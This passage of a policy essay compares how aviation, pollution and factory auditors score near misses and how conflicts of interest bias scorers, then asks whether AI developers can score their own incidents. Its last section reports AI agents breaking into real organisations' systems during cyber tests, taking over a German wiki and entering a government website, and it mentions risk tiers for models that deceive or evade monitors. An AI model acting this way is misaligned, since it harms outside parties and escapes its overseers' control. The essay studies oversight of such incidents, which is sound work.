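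Air traffic control organisations have another method, the Risk Analysis Tool from Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation. Its "severity" score measures how close an event came to an accident, not how bad the accident would have been.

The authority may score the event again from scratch or convert the company's score. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) sets out how to convert scores from the airline method and the Eurocontrol tool. The authority finds the new score's letter from the type of occurrence and the aircraft's weight class, both of which are in the report. It finds the digit by converting the airline's rating of the remaining barriers or the Eurocontrol tool's overall score.

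Suppose the airline in the runway case rated the possible outcome as catastrophic and the remaining barriers as "limited". The authority would not need the first rating, because it can look up a runway collision involving a heavy airliner and get X. It would take the digit directly from the "limited" rating. The conversion replaces the company's judgement of severity, which an outsider could work out from the facts, but keeps its judgement of how close the event came to an accident, which is more open to argument. A four-step rating is also less detailed than a total worked out barrier by barrier.

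The lookup can also go wrong for small aircraft. Under the full method, any aircraft over a heavily populated area belongs in the class for more than 100 deaths. The conversion uses weight, not location, so a light aircraft that nearly came down on a city could get too low a letter unless an official corrected it.

Some reports do not fit the procedure. If a report lacks the type of occurrence or the weight class, officials have to work out the letter by the full method. A Eurocontrol score that covers only the ground side has to be converted manually, and the tool's scores for purely air-traffic-management events cannot be converted.

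The European Commission required each member state to report on its use of the scale by 31 March 2026, and requires another report every five years. These reports could show how much difference the authorities' review makes by recording how often authorities change a company's score, and in which direction. However, the rules do not require those figures, and states have to send the reports to the Commission and EASA but do not have to publish them. Without the figures, outsiders cannot tell whether an authority checks every score or endorses whatever it receives.

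Accident investigators may add another score. Pelchen-Medwed suggests they could use red and upper yellow scores to identify serious incidents that might otherwise be overlooked among the reports. They could rely on the aviation authority's score or rescore the event themselves, and she advises each country to agree on whose score takes precedence.

### American programmes mostly collect and analyse

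American aviation solved the separate problem of getting people to report at all. In 1975, after the crash of TWA Flight 514, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, set up its own reporting scheme. Pilots had an obvious reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power to punish pilots, to receive and process the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has done so since 1976.

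Anyone in aviation can send NASA a report. Analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read it, remove identifying details, and add it to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

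NASA's analysts sort and label the reports but do not score how close each event came to an accident. Scoring would be hard because they usually have only one person's account and do not investigate whether it is accurate.

Joint review committees know more about each event. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, airline employees report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a committee with one representative each from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA. The three try to agree on whether the report qualifies for the programme and how to respond, for example with extra training for the pilot or a clearer procedure for everyone. If a report qualifies, the employee is largely safe from punishment. If the committee cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA's representative decides.

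The committee therefore mainly decides how to treat the report, and its members do not have to score the danger. Airlines often give these reports a risk rating for their own use. European authorities have a duty to review and endorse such ratings, but no American rule requires the same. The committee's membership is well suited to scoring, since each side can challenge the others using the same evidence. But if a severe score could count against the employee or the airline, the union and the company would both have a reason to argue for a mild one.

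The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which began in 2007, deals with patterns across the industry. Airlines contribute employee reports and flight recorder data to MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA. MITRE's analysts measure the rates of events such as unstable approaches and automatic warnings that the ground is too close. An airline can compare its own rate with the industry's but cannot look up a competitor's. The FAA and the industry direct the programme jointly and have agreed not to use its data for punishment.

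Flight-recorder data has a big advantage over reports because it does not depend on anyone noticing or admitting a mistake. MITRE can count warnings that a crew never mentioned. But scoring those warnings as precursors requires examining each one, because a simple count gives a warning in clear weather with the runway in view the same weight as a warning in cloud beside a mountain.

The FAA grades some events itself, such as aircraft or vehicles entering a runway when they should not. But grades and shared data do not guarantee action. The FAA failed to act on repeated near misses around Washington's Reagan airport before a helicopter and an airliner collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people.

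### The UK Airprox Board

An Airprox is a situation in which a pilot or controller believes that the distance between aircraft, together with their positions and speeds, may have compromised safety. A report requires only that belief, not a measured distance. The UK Airprox Board investigates each report and rates the risk of collision.

The UK Airprox Board's *Terms of Reference and Guidance for Members, Advisors and Observers* (2025) lists 17 disciplines, 11 civilian and 6 military. Each has one vote, even if more than one of its members attends. Airline flying has two of the 17 places, and the others include gliding, paragliding, drones, helicopters and several kinds of air traffic control. Organisations such as pilots' associations nominate most members, who sit as individual experts rather than as representatives. The Board's Director invites the members, chairs the meetings and has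 a casting vote.

The Civil Aviation Authority and the Military Aviation Authority each pay half of the Board's costs. Their specialists may advise the panel and correct its facts, but they cannot vote on the rating. This only partly separates expertise from the decision, because the Board also relies on civil regulators and a military radar unit for much of its evidence. The Board's description of its work as "quasi-independent" seems fair.

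#### From report to rating

Airlines report to the Board through the civil regulator's compulsory scheme, and the armed forces report through their own. Private pilots can report voluntarily through a website or an app. A permanent staff of five inspectors and four administrators gathers the accounts, the results of any outside investigation and the operators' comments. They send Board members a factual summary at least a week before the monthly meeting.

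The members normally assess 20 to 25 cases between nine and five, or about 20 minutes per case. For simple cases, the staff can draft the findings and propose a rating, which leaves more time for difficult ones but gives the members a first score to agree with. Scoring in the other cases is not fully blind either, because pilots' accounts usually include their own view of the collision risk.

The panel chooses one of five categories:

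- **A:** there was a risk of collision.
- **B:** safety was not assured.
- **C:** there was no risk of collision.
- **D:** the evidence was too thin or contradictory to decide.
- **E:** the event met the criteria for a report, but normal safety standards applied.

If the members disagree, the final report records the opposing views and the arguments for them, and the Director can call a vote. A reader can therefore see that a B was nearly an A, and why. The European scale and the NRC's published scores have no equivalent procedure.

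The people and organisations involved see a draft and have eight working days to respond. The staff correct errors of fact, but they will not negotiate over a rating "simply because" it may be "unpalatable". If the rating depended on a fact that turns out to be wrong, the staff go back to the relevant members, and exceptional new information can bring the case before the panel again. The NRC treats licensees' comments similarly, but it argues with companies over a calculation, whereas the Board's ratings rest only on its members' judgement.

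The Board's members do not see the names of the people or companies involved, and its published reports omit them. This should make it harder for members to favour a colleague or be lenient with a particular airline, although experienced members may still recognise an operator from the aircraft and the route. Omitting names from the reports also prevents the public from using the ratings to judge particular companies.

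#### A silver object near Guildford

In June 2026 a Boeing 777 was climbing through 5,800 feet near Guildford, south-west of London, when its crew saw something shiny pass in the opposite direction. According to IBTimes UK's *British Airways Pilots Report 50FT Near-Miss With Mysterious Object*, the pilot compared its size to "four toasters" and estimated that it passed 50 feet above the right wing. The crew took no avoiding action. Investigators found no matching contact in the radar recordings.

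In September the panel put the event in Category A, concluding that chance had played a major part or that there had been a definite risk of collision. It was the only A among 13 reports that month about drones, balloons and other objects. The Board's record does not name the airline, but British Airways commented on the event to the press.

The rating depended almost entirely on an estimate made in a moment, and a stricter panel might have chosen D. The UK Airprox Board's *Analysis of Airprox in UK Airspace*, its annual report for 2024, gives some reason to doubt such estimates. In one case it describes, the pilot of a crewed aircraft did see a drone, but the pilot and the drone's operator gave very different estimates of how far apart the two aircraft were. The Board wondered whether anyone can judge the distance to a drone accurately, because drones vary so much in size. But if every unidentified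 object led to a D, the briefest encounters would never be rated. In an earlier case, the Board could not identify an object even from a cockpit recording, and rated the encounter B.

The categories also leave out severity. The UK Airprox Board's *Assessment Summary Sheet for UKAB Meeting on Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026) records another category A event, involving two Cessna 152s at Leeds East airfield. One was already flying the circuit around the airfield while the other was joining it, according to FLYER's *Close encounters in the circuit lead to Airprox report* (2026). Cessna 152s are two-seat training aircraft, so a collision could have killed up to four people, compared with several hundred in the Boeing.

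The European scale would rate the two cases differently. If only luck prevented a collision in each, the Boeing would get an X for its size and a 1 for closeness, while the Cessnas would get M1, which is worth a tenth as much. The UK Airprox Board's *Contributory factors and risk ratings* explains that the panel rates what happened, not what might have happened. That rule spares the members some speculation, but it makes the ratings a poor guide to where the most lives are at stake.

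#### What the annual figures can show

The Board assessed 298 Airprox from 2024, about 10% more than in the previous year. It considered 120 of them risk-bearing (Category A or B).

| Type of encounter in 2024 | Total | Risk-bearing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between crewed aircraft | 208 | 75 | 36% |
| With drones and other objects | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| All | 298 | 120 | 40% |

The UK Airprox Board says the drone encounters are dangerous because airliners tend to meet drones while taking off or landing, when the crew are busy and have no time to turn away. That is plausible, but uncertain distances may also contribute to the higher share, if panels lean towards caution when they have only the pilot's estimate.

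The Board received 208 reports of events between crewed aircraft, its highest number ever. Many events probably go unreported, and the Board thinks the rise may partly reflect its own efforts to encourage reports. It does not conclude that flying became more dangerous. The share of these events that were risk-bearing has stayed roughly constant for ten years, which fits the Board's explanation better than a sudden decline in safety. Weather and the amount of flying also affect the numbers.

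More recent monthly results vary a good deal. In January 2026, the panel rated two of 22 cases A and six B. The UK Airprox Board's *Assessment Summary Sheet for UKAB Meeting on 15th July 2026* (2026) lists 15 cases, with six Bs and no As. The panel rates so few cases a month that a change of one or two As means very little.

### Access, speed, independence and openness

The three arrangements have different strengths:

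| | European Union | US voluntary programmes | UK Airprox Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores | The company, then the authority | Nobody on a common scale | A panel of 17 disciplines |
| Access | Compulsory reports, and the power to request analyses | What staff and airlines volunteer, including flight-recorder data | Pilots' and controllers' accounts, plus radar recordings |
| Speed | Days to report and up to three months to analyse, with no deadline for endorsement | Fast alerts about urgent hazards | Monthly meetings; under three months for the Guildford case |
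| Independence | The authority can overrule the company but sees its score | NASA and MITRE cannot punish anyone; the FAA sits on the review committees | Companies have no say in the rating; two regulators pay for it |
| Openness | Anonymous totals and trends | NASA publishes reports without names; the other data stays private | Ratings, reasons and disagreements, without names |

Of the two arrangements that produce scores, the European one is arguably more complete, because it covers every kind of aviation accident and the law compels people to report. It gives up openness in return. States must publish an annual safety review with anonymous totals, but they can choose whether to publish individual reports and risk scores without names. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's regulation also says that the exchange of reports should not serve to set "benchmarks for safety performance".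 A regulator or researcher who ranked airlines by their scores would go against the purpose for which people agreed to report.

The American programmes give the strongest protection to people who report, and they probably learn of mistakes that would never appear in a compulsory report. The trade-off is that they don't score individual events. An analyst can see that a certain kind of warning has become more common at an airport, but has no score to show whether those events were one failure or five away from a crash.

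The British panel handles one kind of accident and needs a full day of experts' time for a couple of dozen cases, so it could not work through every occurrence in European aviation. It also has no legal authority. After an encounter between an Airbus A320 and a light aircraft near Luton, it recommended in July 2026 that the Civil Aviation Authority consider reviewing how poor radio phrasing affects safety. The regulator can decline, and if it does, the Board's staff note the reason.

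The UK Airprox Board can only recommend changes, and its annual report suggests that this limits its effect. The same weaknesses recur each year, such as pilots who do not know that another aircraft is nearby and electronic warning devices that cannot detect one another. The Board wants the government to require compatible devices in all British airspace and thinks it may be time for new regulation. It seems independent, since this is a fairly blunt message to the two regulators that fund it.

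## What goes wrong when the scorer has a stake in the result?

Scorers with a stake in the result do not always go easy on whoever pays them. The UK Airprox Board, for example, criticises the regulators that fund it. Precursor scores alone can't show how often such scorers are lenient, because nobody knows the true score of a close call. Pollution is easier to study, because if an auditor reports that a factory's chimney is within the legal limit, someone else can remeasure it. Some of the best evidence on scorers with a stake therefore comes from factories in western India.

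### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chooses and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and send their report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

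The system had safeguards against the conflict of interest. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The pollution board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. It could also close plants that broke pollution limits or cut off their electricity, and it did use such penalties, so a plant could have a lot to lose from an honest report.

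*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how badly audits worked when plants paid for their own. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 for the textile factories that made up most of the sample. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The pollution board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did not follow them up.

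The researchers worked with the board to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed an audit from a private firm. They chose 233 at random for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
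- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings showed.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

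The colleges' visits resembled a blind re-scoring. The colleges had presumably not seen the auditors' figures, because audit reports were not due until the following February. They also had an advantage over someone re-scoring a precursor event, because they could collect fresh evidence from the same chimney.

### Readings just below the limit

To measure how honest the old system was, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that were still under it, without warning the auditors. These are the results for particles in chimney smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre:

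| Share of readings | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules, just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Old rules, above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| New rules, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

The colleges' readings did not cluster below the limit, which counts against two innocent explanations for why other readings did. If plants had aimed to pass narrowly so they could spend as little as possible on filters, or if the government had set the limit at a level that most plants already met, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

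The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Reporting 140 for a plant that was emitting 40 would not have helped the plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to report a narrow pass by default than to measure and document a very low reading. Some false readings therefore probably came from auditors saving themselves work, which the low fees encouraged. Others probably came from auditors protecting the client, which they had reason to do because plants chose their own auditors.

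Under the old rules, 56% of the colleges' readings across all the pollutants were within the limit, but the auditors reported about 85%. Roughly 29 readings in every 100 were therefore falsely reported as within the limit. The new rules reduced these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but some false reporting continued, as the particle readings show.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when working under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the results came from honest firms volunteering for the new scheme. It also suggests that choosing scorers for their good reputation is not enough.

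Similar clustering could be a useful warning sign elsewhere. Anyone who has a large set of precursor scores and knows the threshold that triggers penalties or publicity can check whether too many scores fall just short of it. The pattern alone would not prove bias, because it might have innocent explanations. The researchers in Gujarat could rule those out only because they had re-measured a sample.

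### What honest readings changed

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both sets of rules. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the pollution board's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which gave those plants the most to fear from an honest auditor. The average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to about 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons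 to think the extreme readings were real.

It seems the plants responded to the prospect of a penalty, and the audits mattered because they made one more likely. If the board had kept ignoring the reports, better readings would probably have changed little.

### Changes that came as a package

The 233 plants got random assignment, central payment and re-measurement together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of them would not work alone:

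- If a central fund pays whichever auditor the plant picks, auditors still compete to be lenient.
- If the plant cannot pick its auditor but the fee is too low, the auditor cannot afford to take the measurements.
- If the fee is generous but nobody checks the readings, the plant can still bribe the auditor.

The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to separate because the bonus began a year later. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the evidence is weaker than the random comparison because something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that re-measurement by itself improved accuracy. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a reading re-measured became more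 accurate at plants under the old rules, where they had not expected any checks.

The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The accuracy bonus would be the hardest part to copy for precursor events. The colleges' readings came from instruments, so an auditor could earn the bonus by measuring carefully. Precursor grades depend on judgement, so a bonus for matching a second scorer would reward people for guessing that scorer's grade.

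### Factory auditors' ties, training and pay

Observational studies of other auditors look at some of these influences separately. Many companies use auditors to check that their suppliers' factories follow a code of conduct on matters such as working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors found fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. They also found fewer when the team had visited that supplier before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

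The result for payment fits the evidence from Gujarat, but it does not show that buyer-paid audits are unbiased. A buyer may want a factory to pass so that it can keep ordering from it. In the Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers’ plight ‘worse than ever’*, one industry figure described a brand paying to inspect a factory it wants to do business with as "a bit of the fox guarding the henhouse".

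The result for repeat visits is harder to interpret, because auditors may become friendly with the managers, but a factory may also have fixed the problems they found last time. An earlier account of the same research, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), treats the finding as support for rotating auditors to prevent capture by long-term clients. Rotation may well help, but Gujarat already had a three-year limit and its audits were still unreliable. Auditors who have to leave one client still need to attract another, and a reputation for leniency helps them do so.

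Poorly trained auditors may miss violations even when they have no wish to protect the factory, and the result looks the same as leniency. The earlier account reports that auditors with more training in auditing found more violations, while those with higher educational qualifications did not find significantly more. An organisation that replaced a biased expert with an impartial scorer who didn't understand the system could therefore get scores that are just as low.

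Even a well-trained auditor with no stake in the result depends on the information the factory provides. The Toronto Star reports that Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University studied an auditing company's records from 2011 to 2017 and found that clothing factories in 12 countries gave auditors untrustworthy information 41% of the time. In China, Ethiopia and India, it was more than half the time. The true figures may be higher, since these records can hardly include deceptions that nobody noticed.

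### The FAA and the Washington collision

Government scorers don't need to win clients, but they may be responsible for what they are judging. The FAA runs American air traffic control through one branch, the Air Traffic Organization, and oversees it through another. If a close call shows that a route or procedure is dangerous, the FAA has found a fault in its own work.

One of the FAA's helicopter routes followed the east bank of the Potomac River past Washington's Reagan airport, beneath the path of aircraft landing on runway 33. The route had a height limit of 200 feet there but no defined width. A helicopter flying over the bank at that height would have been about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach, and the gap was smaller further out over the water. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter flying above the limit collided with a PSA Airlines jet that was landing, killing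 all 67 people on the two aircraft.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and has no part in running air traffic control, published its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a year later. The NTSB lists as probable causes that the FAA put the route so close to a runway approach, did not regularly review its routes and the available data, and did not act on recommendations. It also blames an overworked control tower, the helicopter crew for not keeping clear of the jet, and the Army for not making its pilots aware of errors in their altimeters.

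#### The data before the collision

Many precursor events had happened around the airport, and several organisations held records of them:

| Source | What it contained | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and the national data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | 90 close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | The Air Traffic Organization and the data-sharing programme |
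| Reports to NASA | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| Airliners' flight recorders | 5,328 traffic alerts set off by helicopters, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines and the data-sharing programme |
| ARIA, an FAA system that rates collision risk from radar | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | The Air Traffic Organization and the data-sharing programme |
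| PDARS, an FAA system used mainly to study efficiency | 348 encounters within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | The Air Traffic Organization |
| The Army's near-miss reports | None near the airport, October 2019 to February 2025 | The Army |

Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not near misses. Controllers often let pilots who can see each other keep their own distance, and the radar counts do not show when this was happening. But in 210 of the encounters, the aircraft were within 600 feet of each other horizontally as well as 400 feet vertically. In a separate analysis of the stretch of route where the collision happened, 49% of helicopter flights had gone above the height limit at least once.

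The organisations outside the FAA saw only parts of this. The Army did not take part in the data-sharing programme, request FAA data or collect flight data from its helicopters to monitor safety. Helicopter operators did not know when their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision alarm, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation by the head of the NTSB's safety data group (Price, 2026). PSA had its pilots' reports and some recorder data but could not see the measurements from ARIA or PDARS.

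The alarms were also limited at low altitude. An airliner's collision-avoidance system can order the crew to climb or descend, but designers suppressed those orders below 900 feet to avoid too many false alarms. Aircraft landing on runway 33 were below 300 feet when they passed over the helicopter route. The system still gave a weaker alert below 900 feet, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record it.

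#### Why the FAA did not act

The Air Traffic Organization had at least some access to every source in the table except the Army's, but did not identify the risk. FAA officials acknowledged at the NTSB's hearing that it had missed the signs.

One reason was that the FAA had not used some of the data for this purpose. PDARS could show how close helicopters came to airliners and how often they flew too high, but the FAA began tracking this only after the accident. ARIA was closer to a precursor scorer. For each encounter, it combined how close the aircraft were, how close they were about to get and how fast they were converging, then sent the riskiest cases to a review team. But the FAA did not routinely add up these encounters to see where they kept happening. In 2022 it introduced a review process to find such patterns and their causes, but withdrew it for revision after three months and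 still had not put it into use nationwide when the NTSB published its report.

Some figures were also falsely reassuring. Airliners near Reagan airport received 13.9 orders to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7. An official who ranked airports by that rate would have found nothing unusual, because the rate left out everything below 900 feet. Price adds that there was no standard definition of a close encounter, and that the NTSB received conflicting estimates of how many there had been.

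People inside the system had noticed the danger, though. After a near miss between an airliner and a military helicopter in May 2013, a working group formed at the airport's control tower and proposed changes to make the route safer, but the FAA did not adopt them. Price also reports that air traffic staff feared retaliation if they raised safety issues.

The NTSB had recommended for years that the FAA require equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA responded to one of these recommendations by saying its existing requirements were adequate. The NTSB's simulation suggests that such equipment could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact, instead of about 20.

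None of this proves that the FAA ignored the danger to protect itself. The NTSB does not describe anyone deliberately marking an encounter as less serious than it was, and scattered data and an unfinished review process could have produced the same result in an organisation with no stake. The stake seems more likely to have affected which questions the FAA asked. A search for dangerous helicopter routes could only find the FAA's own mistakes, and fixing them might have slowed traffic at a busy airport. The NTSB thinks that air traffic control relied too heavily on pilots seeing each other to keep traffic moving.

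The NTSB also wanted people outside the FAA to examine how the agency runs air traffic control. It asked the Department of Transportation to set up an independent panel on the Air Traffic Organization's safety culture, and asked the department's inspector general to audit how the organisation manages safety and shares data. In the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, chairwoman Jennifer Homendy says the conditions for the accident "were in place long before" that night.

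### A grave estimate and the 737 MAX

The FAA did not calculate the danger near Reagan airport in time, but even when it did calculate a danger, in 2018, it failed to prevent a second accident. In October that year, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia after a faulty sensor caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. All 189 people on board were killed. In December, FAA analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not fixed.

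The FAA had already told pilots how to respond to the fault and allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after many other countries had done so. A committee of the House of Representatives made the estimate public that December.

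An organisation can have a stake in the response to a score even when its analysts get the score right. The FAA's analysts had not played down the risk, so a more independent scorer might have made no difference. The problem was how the FAA responded to their estimate. Because the fifteen estimated crashes were spread over decades, the FAA may have thought the chance of one in the next few months was small enough to accept. It had also certified the aircraft, so grounding it would have meant admitting that the certification had missed something serious.

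### Four sources of bias

A scorer can be biased because of who pays or appoints it, because it is responsible for what it is judging, or because it depends on the judged party for information. Removing one of these sources of bias may leave the others in place.

Payment causes bias when the scorer earns more by being lenient, or earns too little to do the work properly. A fixed fee from a central fund deals with both problems if the fee is high enough. AI developers that hire their own auditors would create the same conflict of interest as the plants in Gujarat did.

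Appointment is a separate problem because a scorer with a fixed fee may still want to be chosen again. Random assignment removes that motive more completely than rotation does, but it requires enough competent scorers. The Gujarat researchers had dozens of audit firms. With only two or three qualified bodies, assignment would leave much less to chance, and each body would soon know the companies it was scoring.

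**Responsibility for the thing judged** can bias scorers even when nobody pays them to be lenient. The FAA had this conflict with its helicopter route, and the US nuclear regulator has a milder form of it when it uses precursor scores to assess its own performance. Moving the scorers to another office of the same agency may help, but the FAA already had an office for overseeing air traffic control and the danger persisted. A scorer from outside the agency would have less to lose by finding fault.

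A scorer who **depends on the judged party for information** can produce a distorted score even if they are paid fairly, chosen at random and not responsible for what they score. Under Gujarat's new rules, plants still knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. The colleges' surprise visits partly solved this by giving the researchers readings that the plants had not prepared for.

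Reducing one of the last two sources of bias can make the other worse. The FAA had most of the data on close encounters but was responsible for the route, while the NTSB was free to criticise the route but could see ARIA's combined data only through an agreement with the data-sharing programme's board. An outside scorer therefore needs a right to the underlying records before an accident happens, and a way to check that they are complete.

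## Can AI developers score their own events?

An AI developer already has the kind of access that investigators of the Potomac collision had to negotiate for. It has the logs of each run, the unreleased models, their training history, and the people who know what normal behaviour looks like. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inherent information deficit" between industry and government. It proposes that developers report to governments and outside experts on near misses as well as actual harm. Some of the team worked at Google DeepMind, so they had seen the deficit from within a developer.

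A developer can also rerun an event, which no nuclear plant can do. Suppose an agent broke off an attack because it worked out that the server belonged to a real company. The developer could put the same model back at the same point in a sealed copy of the test and repeat the run 200 times. If the agent stopped in 180 of them, that safeguard would have an estimated failure rate of 10%. Scorers of AI events otherwise lack such estimates. The estimate would be rough, because an agent that noticed it was in a copy might behave differently, but an outsider couldn't produce even a rough one without the model and the logs.

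Developers can also act faster than an outside body. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its old test records for break-ins on 23 July 2026, and that same day found worrying ones and stopped all its cyber evaluations. An outside body would first have had to learn that there was a reason to search. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into told the company they had not noticed, and it had not yet managed to reach the third.

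Developers may also be more candid when nobody outside is grading them. An engineer who writes "we were lucky" in a private review helps colleagues fix the problem, but the same words in a public score may end up in a headline or a lawsuit. American aviation got more reports by promising not to punish people for them, and Anthropic says it ran its own review in the spirit of a "blameless postmortem". This is a good argument for private scoring, but a much weaker one when outsiders will use the scores to test a developer's safety culture, because developers who know that outsiders will judge them may be less candid.

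### What a high score can cost

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that investigations of serious incidents can inform the company's assessment of a model's risk. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not release the model until it has added enough protection. The rule is sensible, but it means a high score for one event could delay a product. People who want the release therefore have a reason to argue for a lower score, and they work at the same company as the scorer.

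Developers that score their own events also face legal risk. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that after an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. A prosecutor could use a written finding that an event came close to disaster, so a company's lawyers would probably prefer a vaguer document, or none.

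Concern for reputation can also influence a developer's account without making it false. Anthropic compares its own incidents with the one in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and every difference it lists favours Anthropic. For example, it found its incidents through its own review, and its newest model stopped after identifying the target as real. These facts are relevant, but a scorer with no stake would have had little reason to compare the two companies.

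A developer also controls which events reach a scorer. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the story in September, after finding roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI already knew about the takeover but had not made it public. Its explanation, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, was that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

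OpenAI may have been right that the wiki episode was not a security incident. But its second reason, that the episode resembled earlier events, is a poor one for leaving out a precursor event, because a scorer needs to know about repetition. Foam strikes on the space shuttle also resembled earlier foam strikes. If a developer screens out an event, it never gets a score that outsiders could challenge as too low.

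### The ratings developers already publish

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found none, although OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans with "escalation thresholds".

OpenAI has since said that, under its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. This is the closest thing to a precursor score in OpenAI's governance framework, but the framework's description of the plan doesn't list the severity levels or explain how they differ.

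On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* added a public procedure for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and technical staff then investigate it and decide whether to publish. They put each case on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes as ready for disclosure, minor investigation and larger investigation. The tracks sort cases by how much work they need before publication, not by severity, so a trivial event with a confusing cause could end up on the larger investigation track.

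Most ratings that developers publish apply to models. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and risks and may place it on the company's own risk scale. For example, OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, based on how much a model could help an attacker or do by itself. Its tiers for loss of control run from a model that deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests to one whose evasion no monitor could reliably detect. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

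A model rating is a rough estimate of how dangerous a model could be, whereas a precursor score measures how close a particular event came to disaster. Both are useful, and an event can be evidence that a model's rating was wrong. If the company scoring an event has already rated the model as fairly safe, a high score would embarrass the people who made that rating.

Anthropic also publishes a measure of how far AI has automated the company's research. This measure doesn't score events either, but Anthropic's own models did the rating, and a developer might score events the same way. Models can read far more records than people can, but they may share blind spots with the models whose work they are judging, especially if the same company trained both.

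| Rating | What it rates | Who set the scale | Who applies or checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's incident severity | Events | OpenAI | OpenAI's response staff |
| OpenAI's disclosure tracks | How much investigation an event needs | OpenAI | OpenAI's technical staff |
| OpenAI's risk tiers | Models | OpenAI | OpenAI, which may use outside tests and experts as evidence |
| Anthropic's automation measure | Anthropic's research work | Anthropic | Anthropic's own models |

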